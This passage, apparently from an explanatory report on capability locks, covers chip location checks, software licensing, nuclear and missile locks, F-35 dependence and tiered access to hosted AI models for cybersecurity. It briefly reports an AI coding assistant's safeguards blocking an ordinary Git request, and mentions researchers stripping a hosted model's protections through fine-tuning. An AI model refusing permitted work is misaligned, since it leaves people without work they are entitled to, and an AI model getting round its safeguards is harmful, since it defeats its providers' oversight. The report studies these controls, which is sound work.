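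Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, objects to compulsory controls inside them. In an August 2025 blog post, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips do not and should not have kill switches or back doors, which he argued would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. He contrasted these with optional software that the owner controls, such as a service for finding a lost phone. That December, Nvidia announced data-centre monitoring software that can report where chips are, which customers can choose whether to install.

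The disagreement is partly about whether a location check should only report a chip's position or also shut the chip down if it fails. A check that only reports position is not a capability gate, since the chip keeps working wherever it is. Shutting down chips that fail would make the check a capability gate, but a network fault could then stop a lawful customer's data centre.

Even a perfect location check would do little to identify who is using a chip, because customers can rent computing power from another country. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, usually releases a major model every six months, and that this gap is expected to stretch to 12 months or more if the company loses all access to overseas computing. If a company like Moonshot rents chips in a permitted country,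 those chips will pass a location check.

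## Locks tied to payment: software licences and paid features

A software company can check its own sales records to see whether a customer has paid, whereas a geoblock provides only a guess at a user's nationality. It is harder to stop a thousand people from using one purchase, because anyone can copy a program perfectly at almost no cost. Licence locks therefore usually tie a payment to something harder to copy, such as a computer, a user account or a piece of hardware.

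### How a program checks for payment

*Product activation* links a licence to a computer or account through the vendor's server. Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, is a typical example. According to Microsoft, the software contacts a company server every day, or whenever the user signs in to the computer, to verify and extend the licence. If the computer stays offline for more than 30 days, the user can still view and print documents but can't edit them or create new ones until the computer reconnects.

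An employer can revoke access by removing the licence from someone's account, but this may take weeks to take effect. UW-Madison's *Microsoft 365*, a help page for people whose status at the University of Wisconsin changes, describes a 30-day grace period on Windows that may not begin for another 29 days, so a former student could keep editing for almost two months. Macs have no grace period. Microsoft also lets approved organisations keep computers offline for up to 180 days, for example on field trips or at secure sites, which can delay revocation by the same amount.

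Expensive engineering software that few employees use all day often relies on a *licence server* on the customer's own network. A firm might install a program on 100 computers but buy only 20 seats. Each copy takes a seat from the server when it opens and returns it when it closes, so a twenty-first user has to wait. The check needs the office network but not the internet. If a laptop leaves the office, the program usually soon stops running on it, unless the user has borrowed a seat for a fixed period. The vendor revokes permission by not renewing the server's own licence when it expires.

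Microsoft's bulk activation system for Windows also runs on a server in the customer's network, but it sets a minimum number of computers instead of a maximum. Microsoft's *Key Management Services (KMS) activation planning* explains that the server activates ordinary Windows computers only once it has counted 25 machines, and can then activate an unlimited number. Each activation lasts 180 days, and computers try to renew it every seven days. A computer that fails to renew in time gets 30 more days before it enters what Microsoft calls notification mode. The software doesn't stop a company from activating more copies than it bought, so that limit depends on the contract.

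A *hardware key*, or dongle, is a small device that plugs into the computer and contains a secret number. The program sends it a random challenge, and only a device with the right secret can compute the correct reply. This check happens locally, so the program can run offline while the dongle is plugged in. Unless the device has a built-in expiry date, the vendor usually can't revoke the permission without getting the device back. As with the missile fob, anyone who takes the device gets the permission.

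A *signed licence file*, like the ones DJI issued to unlock individual drones, needs no special hardware. It lists the customer and the features they bought, and often an expiry date and a particular computer. The program checks the file on the customer's computer and needs no connection until the licence expires. To cancel the licence sooner, the vendor must get the program to download a list of withdrawn licences, which is impossible if the computer stays offline.

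Any of these methods can lock a single feature instead of the whole program. It is often cheaper to ship everyone the same version and charge some customers to turn on the extras. Carmakers have done this with heated seats, Nvidia slowed cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards, and researchers have proposed paid features inside language models. A permanent purchase can work offline indefinitely, while a monthly one needs an expiry date or a regular connection so that the vendor can turn the feature off again. The check usually runs on the product, which already contains everything the feature needs, so anyone who defeats the check gets the feature.

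### When paying customers lose access

In August 2007, Microsoft's servers began rejecting genuine copies of Windows. According to Microsoft's *So what happened?*, someone had mistakenly sent unfinished code to the live servers. Affected computers lost some visual effects and a performance feature, and Windows Defender would remove only severe threats. A desktop message told owners that their copy was not genuine.

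The problem lasted about 20 hours and affected fewer than 12,000 systems, according to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007). That is a small share of Windows users, but a software consultant in Germany commented under the company's explanation that the false accusation had led him to blame his son and his daughter's friend for stealing the product key, and that both were still angry with him.

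Microsoft had designed the check to fail open, so every copy would have passed if the servers had been down. But the servers were running and returning the wrong result. One reader suggested that Microsoft could have disconnected them while it fixed the problem.

A much broader failure hit Xbox owners in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *16-hour Xbox outage even stopped physical games from working* reports that a licensing service began failing late on 26 July, which stopped people from signing in or launching games on three generations of console. Stefan L (2026), in *Xbox CTO pins Xbox Network downtime on external "licensing service"*, reproduces a statement in which Xbox's technology chief, Scott Van Vliet, said the service was outside Xbox but Xbox depended on it to confirm which games a player owned.

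Some owners couldn't play games from discs either, although Microsoft had intended those to work without its servers. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft still doesn't know why the Xbox outage stopped some physical games* (2026), the discs carry their own licences and consoles can save licences for offline use, but a fault prevented some consoles from using the saved ones correctly. Insider Gaming reports that in August Van Vliet said an update had left some services unresponsive and a bug in the Xbox software had made matters worse. An offline fallback is easy to neglect because customers rarely need it while the servers are working.

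Both of those failures ended within a day, but when a vendor shuts down a licence server for good, customers may lose the product permanently. In its *Creative Suite archive*, a page updated in June 2025, Adobe says owners of Creative Suite 2, 3 and 4 can no longer reinstall the software, even from the original disks, because it has retired the activation servers. Adobe's *Troubleshoot activation limit reached or sign-in failed errors for non-subscription products* adds several versions of Acrobat to the list. However, an Adobe help page updated in September 2025 includes "Creative Suite 6 and earlier" among the products that owners can reactivate with a new sign-in method, so it is unclear whether the oldest versions are permanently lost.

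Foundry, a maker of visual-effects software, moved to a new licence server in December 2023 but kept the old one running until 30 April 2025 for people with older versions of Mari, its 3D painting program. After that, individual customers with login-based licences could no longer activate Mari 6.0 or earlier, according to Foundry's *Important update for older versions of Mari with Login-Based licensing*.

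A vendor could prevent this kind of loss by releasing a final version without the check. Once a product has stopped selling, free copies cost the vendor little.

### The harvesters that wouldn't start

In spring 2022, Russian troops occupying the Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer. Fylyppov and Lister's CNN report, *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, describes how the thieves moved some of them more than 700 miles to Chechnya. The machines' GPS equipment showed where they had gone. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, which cost $300,000 each, they found that somebody had locked them remotely.

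CNN's account of the lock relies on one unnamed contact in Melitopol, but it has some support. DW reports that Väderstad, a Swedish manufacturer whose machines were among those stolen, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that a remote lock was stopping the machines from working. It is less clear who gave the order. Farm Equipment (2022), a trade publication, credits Agrotek, but The Drive (2022) notes that reports didn't identify who had disabled the machines.

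This was remote disabling rather than a capability gate, but it relied on a connection to a product in someone else's possession, which a vendor also needs to cancel a licence early.

The lock didn't deter the thieves, who apparently discovered it only after the journey, but it made the stolen harvesters less valuable to them, at least for a while. CNN's contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and could still make some money by selling the harvesters for parts.

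In Pluralistic's *About those kill-switched Ukrainian tractors*, the writer Cory Doctorow warned that what John Deere had done to the looters could happen to farmers anywhere. A remote order can stop a harvester for its owner as well as for a thief, and a farmer who loses a harvester for a week at the wrong time could lose much of a crop.

### How strong does a lock need to be?

A licence lock can work even if some people bypass it, because the vendor only needs most customers to find copying more trouble than paying. The trouble includes searching for a working copy, risking malware, going without updates and perhaps breaking a law against bypassing digital locks. If a million people want a $100 feature in a photo editor and 1% of them get it without paying, the vendor loses at most $1 million out of a possible $100 million, and actually less, because some of those people would never have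 bought it.

The same failure rate could be unacceptable for a dangerous ability. Suppose an AI model also has a million users, and 100 of them want to use a locked ability to cause a disaster. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The real risk is probably greater, because people planning a disaster may try harder than people hoping to save $100, and the first to succeed could help the other 99.

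When a premium feature leaks, the vendor can recover by cutting the price, improving the next version or moving the feature to its own servers. DW reports that some American farmers have used pirated Ukrainian versions of John Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions. The piracy may have cost Deere some repair income, but DW still described the company as the world's largest maker of agricultural machinery.

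Suppose the leaked ability is finding unknown flaws in hospital software and writing code to exploit them. A commercially trivial leak, with only a few copies and hardly any lost sales, could still harm patients if one copy reaches a criminal gang. The vendor can't make up for that harm with next year's sales, and if the gang has the model's weights, the vendor can't take the ability back either.

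The higher stakes also affect what the lock should do when a check fails. Microsoft could let every copy of Windows pass during an outage because a free day for people with pirated copies costs it very little. If an AI provider did the same with a dangerous ability, attackers would have a reason to cause outages. The provider therefore has good reason to keep the ability locked whenever a check fails, even though honest customers will sometimes lose access, as the Xbox owners did. It also can't retire an old lock by publishing a version without one, unless the ability is no longer dangerous.

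A safety lock can still be useful even if somebody can break it. In the example with 100 would-be attackers, reducing each one's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% would reduce the chance that at least one succeeds from about 63% to about 10%.

Many kinds of misuse also do their damage through numerous small incidents, so the commercial reasoning applies to them quite well. If a lock keeps half of would-be scammers from using a model to write fraudulent messages, it may prevent a large share of the fraud even though the other half get past the lock. A lock can discourage people by making the model more trouble than their next-best option, but it won't prevent much harm if that option is nearly as good.

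Delay can also be valuable, depending on what defenders do with the time. If a lock on finding software flaws holds for six months, and the vendor meanwhile gives approved security teams access, those teams can repair many of the flaws before attackers get the same ability. Six months would help less against instructions for a biological weapon, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer.

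These benefits are a good reason to add a lock to a model the vendor would release anyway, but a much weaker reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without the lock. To justify releasing such a model, the vendor would need to expect the lock to hold until other defences were ready, or be confident that the harm after a breach would be tolerable.

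## Locks on exported weapons

Arms exporters have long had to worry about losing control of weapons they can't get back. In the 1980s the United States supplied Afghan resistance groups with several hundred shoulder-fired Stinger missiles. After Soviet troops left in 1989, the United States offered $100,000 or more for each missile, but according to Small Arms Survey it got back only a few dozen. Locks that needed periodic renewal would have let it withdraw permission to use the missiles without having to find them. Engineers had already built code locks for nuclear weapons.

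### The permissive action link

In the early 1960s the United States kept hundreds of nuclear weapons in allied countries such as Greece and Turkey, with only a token American guard. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* quotes an account by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, of an airfield in Germany. An aircraft stood ready for take-off with working nuclear weapons on board and an allied pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When an inspector asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot decided to leave, he said he would shoot the pilot, and the inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

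Kennedy ordered that the roughly 7,000 nuclear weapons then spread among NATO commands come under firm American control by technical means, whether American or allied forces had custody of them. The *permissive action link*, or PAL, provides this control. The US Department of Defense handbook *Nuclear Surety* defines it as a device that prevents a nuclear weapon from arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code.

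In a permissive action link (PAL), a component inside the weapon stays inert until it receives protected information released by an outside authority. Small Arms Survey describes the simplest form as two tamper-proof boxes, one buried in the weapon and one outside it, each useless alone. The weapon needs the information to work, not just to pass a yes-or-no check, so a thief who removed the check would still lack something essential. This makes a PAL more like an AI model with a withheld module than one with a password.

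### The people and codes behind the lock

Only the President can authorise the use of an American nuclear weapon. When an allied unit was to deliver one, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) required valid orders from both NATO and American commanders before the US unit guarding the weapon could hand it over. The NATO orders authorised the allied unit to carry out the mission, and the American orders authorised the guards to transfer and release the weapon.

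The codes also need managing. If every weapon had the same code, a technician who learned it while replacing a part could unlock all of them. Giving each small batch its own code limits the damage, but then somebody has to translate one presidential order into the right codes for many batches. The system must also prevent a technician who knows one weapon's code from working out the master code. If the President authorises some weapons in a crisis and then stands them down, those weapons need new codes. Small Arms Survey notes that an American system for managing the codes, developed in about 1995, required nine custom software tools and five custom hardware tools.

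Every step depends on people, whom the Department of Defense vets before they start and re-evaluates periodically. Its two-person rule requires at least two of them to be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know the task well enough to spot the other doing something wrong.

Adding checkers helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because people who expect somebody else to check tend to check less carefully themselves. If one person misses an error one time in ten, five independent checkers should all miss it only once in 100,000 times. Anderson contrasts this figure with a 2007 incident in which US Air Force staff mistakenly loaded six missiles with live nuclear warheads onto a plane in North Dakota and flew them to Louisiana. The warheads were missing for 36 hours. Five checks should have caught the mistake. Among the failures, the storage handlers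 had an out-of-date schedule, the control centre didn't look up the identification numbers, and the navigator didn't look at the wing carrying the live missiles.

Key holders can also undermine their own lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said Strategic Air Command resisted the new controls and left the authorisation codes for its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. Others say this was true of only one of the codes.

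### What if nobody is left to release the code?

People who work with American nuclear weapons have an "always/never rule" that the weapons must always work when the President orders it and never detonate otherwise. A PAL helps with "never" by staying locked when something fails, but this also puts "always" at risk. From the late 1970s, American planners feared that a Soviet strike could kill everyone authorized to release the codes and leave the arsenal intact but useless.

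Their solution was a backup system that let several officials or commanders unlock weapons jointly. The mathematics behind it is called *secret sharing*, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. Suppose the secret code is 7. Draw the line y = 7 + 3x and give three officials one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points, follow it back to x = 0 and read off 7, so the code survives if one official dies. One official alone can't find the code, because lines through a single point can cross the y-axis anywhere.

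Britain worried that the American approach could leave a submarine commander unable to fire after the United States had been destroyed. According to Anderson, British submarines instead keep what the crew needs to fire in safes on board, along with a letter from the Prime Minister about when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire without a code from shore, so Britain has to trust them.

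### A lock for shoulder-fired missiles

Once a shoulder-fired missile is stolen, neither guards nor a president can control its use. In 2003 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their arms-export controls, agreed that such missiles should have built-in locks. Their *Elements for Export Controls* commits producer countries to putting "launch control features" into newly designed missiles as the technology becomes available to them, with the proviso that these features "should not adversely affect the operational effectiveness" of the missile for its legal user.

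That wording left producers a lot of discretion. Most of them, including the United States, had introduced no new models by 2015, so the clause hadn't yet applied to them. A producer could also say that the technology was not available or that it would hinder the soldier. The G8 group of large economies made a weaker promise, to examine whether such features were feasible.

In a February 2015 study, Small Arms Survey concluded that apparently no shoulder-fired missile yet had a secure use control. The study considered three ways to add one, all of which were difficult because these missiles sit in storage for years without power and then have to work within seconds. A Stinger's battery lasts 45 seconds once activated, and operators train to fire within ten.

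The manufacturer could design the missile's battery to fail after a set period. This needs no codes, and soldiers could throw away expired batteries. But the period would start at the factory, so it would have to last one to five years to allow for manufacture and delivery. A thief could have a working missile for most of that time. Militants had also powered some older missiles without the original batteries, so the launcher would need to recognise approved ones.

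A satellite position check could outlast the missile's battery, because a receiver that has been switched off can take 15 minutes to find its position. Keeping the receiver on would require another battery, which somebody would have to inspect and charge. The study suggested using the satellites only as a clock, since a time signal arrives in less than a millisecond. The missile could then compare the time with a stored expiry date, but it would no longer check its position.

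**A key or code** is quicker at the moment of firing, but it requires a secure way to renew the codes. The study found some promise in a device that Stinger crews wear on their belts to identify friendly aircraft. The device goes back to headquarters every few days for new identification codes, and permission to fire could be renewed at the same time. However, crews can currently fire without the device, and making it compulsory would require substantial changes to the launcher.

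The designers would also have to decide what happens after someone enters several wrong codes. If the missile destroyed itself, a thief would get no more chances, but an authorised soldier who made mistakes would lose an expensive weapon. New locks also wouldn't secure the thousands of unlocked missiles already in circulation.

### The Polish launch codes

It later emerged that one producer had been fitting locks for years before the study came out. In November 2021 Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons in war zones, published a report on arms in eastern Ukraine. The War Zone's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use* cited a footnote where the Polish government confirmed that Grom missiles, made by the state-owned company Mesko, have individual starting codes to prevent unauthorised use. Poland had exported the missiles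 in question to Georgia in 2007. The War Zone said this was apparently the first confirmed use control on a missile of this type.

The footnote omits who held the codes, which determines what kind of lock it was. If Poland gave Georgia all the codes along with the missiles, Georgia had an owner's password that protected against thieves. If Poland kept the codes and released them for limited periods, Poland had a vendor-held key. Poland said that Georgian forces used many of the missiles in their war with Russia in August 2008. If the locks were active, Georgian crews must have had working codes by then, but that is consistent with either arrangement.

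The locks may not have worked well. Georgian troops abandoned some of the missiles on the battlefield, and Russian forces may have taken them. Ukrainian forces later recovered two Grom launch tubes and a launcher grip after a battle with Russian-backed groups in the Donbas. One tube still held its missile, but the other was empty and appeared to have been fired. Somebody may have got past the lock, had the code, or fired the missile before the tube reached Ukraine. The Grom shows that a producer could export a missile with a coded lock, but it is unclear whether the lock was secure.

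### Zittrain's case for kill switches

Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued for locks on a much wider range of weapons in a 2014 *Scientific American* essay, *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*.

1. **Exported weapons get captured and turned against their owners.** That summer the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul, along with enough American-supplied equipment for three army divisions, including tanks and helicopters. It used its new weapons to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish forces. The United States then sent the Kurds more weapons, adding to the supply.
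2. **The technology already exists.** Phone thefts fell after Apple let owners disable stolen iPhones. A tank could have an expiry date that moves forward whenever it receives a digitally signed signal from a satellite. Renewal would happen automatically unless somebody reported the tank stolen.
3. **Somebody suitable could hold the switch.** Zittrain suggested the buyer, the supplying government or the UN Security Council.
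4. **Exporting weapons without a lock is also a choice.** People die from it, so the lack of a lock is not a neutral default.

He concluded that governments should look seriously at kill switches, not that they should install them everywhere at once.

The Mosul example supports him fairly well. ISIS took the city in June and the dam in August, so a 30-day expiry could have disabled some of the captured equipment in between. The iPhone comparison is weaker. Most phone thieves give up if the phone has no resale value, but an armed group wants to use the tank and may have a government's engineers to help. A mistaken lockout is also much more serious in a tank than on a phone, because it can get the crew killed in battle.

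Zittrain acknowledged that a switch might fail when needed, but thought it worse that one might go off when nobody wanted it to. Tanks start without an ignition key because soldiers lose keys in battle, and armies would rather risk a theft than have a crew stuck outside. An enemy that hacked the switch could disable a whole army's equipment at once.

Digital signatures would make a renewal signal very hard to forge, but they don't stop an enemy from jamming a real one. A long interval between renewals protects an army against jamming but delays revocation, as with offline software licences. If a tank can work for 30 days without a renewal, a thief may be able to use it for up to 30 days.

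Zittrain's last worry was that confidence in kill switches could lead governments to export more weapons. Suppose a lock prevents 80% of the harm that stolen missiles would otherwise cause. If exports stay the same, the harm falls to a fifth of its old level. If the exporter feels safe enough to send six times as many missiles, and thieves get the same share of them, the harm rises to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 times what it was without locks. The harm would be much greater if somebody then found an easy way to defeat the lock, because the extra missiles would already be abroad.

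### The CIA's place-and-time limit

The CIA seems to have explored a lock of this kind for missiles. In December 2019 the Dutch researcher Jos Wetzels told a conference in Leipzig about a design he had found among CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The Business Standard's *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies* reports that the design would have restricted the use of a shoulder-fired missile "to a particular time and a particular place". The files were mislabeled, so few people had noticed them.

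The documents appear to date from 2014 and 2015, when the media reported that such missiles had reached rebels in Syria. Wetzels thought the lock might have been meant to keep missiles on the Syrian battlefield, but he couldn't tell whether anyone had built it. The CIA declined to comment. Outside experts found his analysis plausible. Experts also said the technology could persuade the United States to hand out powerful weapons more often, which is what Zittrain had feared.

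A rebel crew with one of these missiles might face an approaching helicopter in the permitted area, on a permitted day, when the missile can't pick up a satellite signal. If the lock fails closed, the missile won't fire and the helicopter may kill the crew. An enemy that knows about the lock therefore has a strong reason to jam satellite signals before every attack. If the lock fails open, the crew can defend itself, but a terrorist near an airport can also fire a stolen missile wherever the signal is missing, and can defeat the geofence by blocking the signal.

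DJI designed its geofence mainly for careless pilots, so it could accept a drone that kept flying without a signal. A missile lock is meant to stop deliberate misuse, and failing open would defeat most of that purpose. But a lock that fails closed would sometimes stop the legal user from firing, which seems to break the Wassenaar proviso. A strict reading of the proviso would rule out nearly any effective lock.

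Making the check earlier could partly ease the dilemma. Small Arms Survey suggested activating a missile for a short period in the hours or days before an expected battle. The crew would then need no signal when the helicopter appeared, and the missile could still fail closed once the period ended. But the missile would also work for anyone who captured it during that period, and it would be inactive if an attack came unexpectedly. Wetzels called the CIA's design "not a watertight solution" and listed several weaknesses that insurgents could exploit.

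### The F-35 and control without a lock

A supplier can also control a weapon by setting conditions on resupply. According to The War Zone, the CIA reportedly required Syrian rebel groups to provide video of themselves firing their American anti-tank missiles before it would give them more. Each missile worked without a code, but a group that sold or hid its missiles could not easily get new ones.

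The F-35, an American fighter jet that many allied countries fly, involves dependence on a much larger scale. Rumours that the United States can remotely disable exported F-35s spread widely in 2025, as its relations with allies deteriorated. Lockheed Martin's *The F-35 Advantage* calls the kill switch "a false narrative". The company makes and sells the jet, so it has an interest in denying this, but it also cites several buyers. Switzerland's defence ministry said that nobody can remotely control or block the aircraft, and the Czech ministry also ruled out remote interference. The head of Belgium's armed forces said he had no indication that it was possible. *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the rumours as completely unsubstantiated.

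He also argues that the United States wouldn't need a kill switch, because F-35 operators depend on it in three ways:

- **Software updates** reach almost every F-35 through a network that the American-led programme runs.
- **Mission data** tells the aircraft about threats such as enemy air defences, and helps to plan a route around them. Foreign operators have this data prepared in the United States, under the supervision of the US military and Lockheed Martin. Without current data, the enemy is more likely to detect the jet and shoot it down.
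- **Spare parts** come through a supply chain subject to American export controls. Even the US military has struggled to get enough of them, and Trevithick expects that jets without this support would soon be unable to fly.

None of these is a capability gate, because the aircraft doesn't check for permission before it takes off. Stopping the support would still work a little like refusing to renew one of Zittrain's expiry dates, except that the buyer could fly its jets on the day of the cut-off and would gradually lose the use of them as parts wore out and the mission data aged. This delay would give the buyer some time to negotiate or look for other suppliers. The supplier's power is also hard to remove, because there is no lock for the buyer to bypass.

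In February 2026 Gijs Tuinman, the Dutch state secretary for defence, suggested on a radio station's podcast that buyers could get around the F-35's software restrictions. According to a machine translation, he said that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone". To *jailbreak* a device is to remove its maker's restrictions on what software it can run. He said he shouldn't be talking about this and gave no details. He also said the F-35 was still better than other fighters even without updates.

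The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’* (2026) points out that outsiders can't verify Tuinman's claim and that he may have been repeating speculation. The aircraft has more than eight million lines of code, and the Netherlands is not known to have had direct access to them. A country that altered its jets without permission might permanently lose official upgrades and new mission data.

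Trevithick doubts that a buyer could recreate the mission planning on its own, even if it could change the software. The buyer would also still need spare parts. If the United States cut off supplies in response, the Dutch would soon be unable to fly their jailbroken jets, and they have no other fighter aircraft. Europe has factories that assemble the F-35 and its engine, but they rely on components from the United States.

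Using this power would also harm the United States. The Aviationist argues that a cut-off could permanently damage foreign sales of American products and leave Europe more dependent on American forces, which Washington says it doesn't want. These risks give buyers some protection because they are a reason for restraint, but a future administration could weigh them differently.

Israel negotiated for more independence in using its F-35s before it needed it. As of February 2026, it was the only buyer publicly known to have won the right to install its own software on the aircraft. It can also operate them outside the American-run network and carry out major maintenance itself. Britain comes closest among the other buyers, since a British company wrote parts of the code and Lockheed Martin says the British fleet operates independently.

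Even Israel still draws on the shared pool of spare parts. Campaigners have pressed several countries to stop supplying parts for Israeli jets. Some governments have replied that they can't withhold parts from one user, because they deliver them to the shared pool, which supplies every operator.

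## Access tiers on hosted AI models

A provider can cut off a customer of a hosted AI model at once, because every answer comes from the provider's computers, whereas a country with F-35s could keep flying them for a while after the United States stopped supporting them. Anthropic and OpenAI use their control over access to give vetted cybersecurity professionals abilities that they withhold from everyone else.

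### How a tier changes what a model will do

An *access tier* is a level of permission on a customer's account. It determines which models the customer can use and which *classifiers* apply. A classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those that look dangerous. To get a higher tier, a customer proves who they are and describes the work they want to do, and the provider decides whether to approve the request. The provider also monitors what the customer does and can lower or remove the tier. These controls don't require changing a model's weights.

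Providers check identity because a request reveals little about the person making it. Scale Labs points out that defenders scan networks for weaknesses and take apart attackers' tools, using the same techniques and vocabulary as attackers, so a single prompt rarely shows which side someone is on. A classifier that sees only the prompt will let some attackers through or block some defenders.

It can also block people who are doing neither. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, to look for interesting patterns in some new settings for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked the request, and the error message linked to a form for requesting an adjustment to them. Anthropic approved Helton a few days later.

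### Project Glasswing and the first verification programme

In April 2026, Anthropic had just started two access schemes. The more exclusive was Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have used the flaw to crash it. Anthropic wanted the organisations behind critical software to fix such flaws before attackers had a similar model.

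The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. CyberScoop reports that Glasswing began with roughly 50 organisations and added about 150 more in 15 countries that June. Anthropic said at the time that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release such a model to everyone.

The other scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, relaxed the safeguards on Anthropic's less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. It granted this permission to specific accounts. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, lists the accounts whose safeguards the company had adjusted.

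In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos 5 without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan their code and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't ask it to write an attack. Because this tier restricts the form of the output, Anthropic needs to know much less about the customer.

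### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older programme on 6 October 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work and that verified professionals can now apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, gave these details in early December. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt to break into a system, and an *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

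| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but running late because of high demand |
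| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

All three tiers include the same Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so a higher tier mainly means fewer blocks. Some uses, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data, are forbidden in every tier.

Tiers with fewer blocks require stricter checks. An individual applying for Defense Access goes through Anthropic's usual identity check and describes their security work. A company's own testing team that wants Red Team Access must document its security programme, confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves each test in advance, and show evidence of its members' skills. It must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new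 applicant for Specialized Access. Glasswing members moved into this tier without new approval for current models.

Anthropic tested the access tiers on CyScenarioBench, which, according to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. Todd reports the results in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The safeguards on the generally available model blocked the first prompt every time. They blocked 46 of 50 trials with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 of 50 trials, the same success rate as without safeguards.

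The classifiers therefore separate Defense Access from Red Team Access quite well, but they don't restrain Red Team customers on these tasks. Anthropic still blocks some actions in that tier, such as deploying ransomware. For most other offensive work, it has to rely on vetting customers well and noticing if they misbehave.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red tiers

OpenAI had a similar scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber. By June 2026 it offered customers GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, GPT-5.5 with "more precise safeguards" for verified defenders, or GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised model for authorised attacks. On 10 August the company reorganised the scheme into two tiers of Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes.

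Daybreak Blue gave approved customers GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, without the system that screens cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol trained further to be better at some security tasks and less likely to refuse them. A Red customer therefore uses different weights from an ordinary customer, but OpenAI still controls access by checking accounts on its own computers.

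OpenAI measured how often each arrangement completed advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack:

| Arrangement | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the screening system made almost no difference to these requests, because Sol's own training still led it to refuse them. OpenAI had to train another model to lift those refusals. The test covered only unusually sensitive work, so Blue may still be useful for everyday defence. A model that refuses less isn't always better at the job. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter, less detailed reports.

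OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* says the company doesn't let customers fine-tune the Red model. Customers therefore can't use fine-tuning to remove its protections the way researchers have with another hosted model.

Blue has since become less useful for working with the newest models. According to OpenAI's help page as of 30 November, the company relaxes the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol only for Red customers. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, although the August announcement described both tiers as available to approved individuals.

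Red customers no longer have access to every model. They need separate approval to use *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which OpenAI released on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates the model's cybersecurity abilities as Critical on its own risk scale, one level above GPT-5.6-Cyber.

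### An exemption for biology

Anthropic used account-level exemptions in biology before it used them in cybersecurity. In May 2025 it introduced classifiers to stop its most advanced model from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It exempted some users after manually checking that their organisation was legitimate, complied with its policies and kept information secure.

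The biology and cybersecurity permissions are separate, so a penetration tester with Specialized Access still faces the ordinary biology safeguards. This makes sense because nothing in the cybersecurity application shows that the tester can be trusted with hazardous information about pathogens.

### Have defenders used their head start?

The main argument for tiers is that defenders need the same abilities as attackers. A hospital's security team can't easily tell whether a flaw is dangerous without trying to exploit it. Tiers let the provider allow that work for some users and block it for others, which can give defenders a head start.

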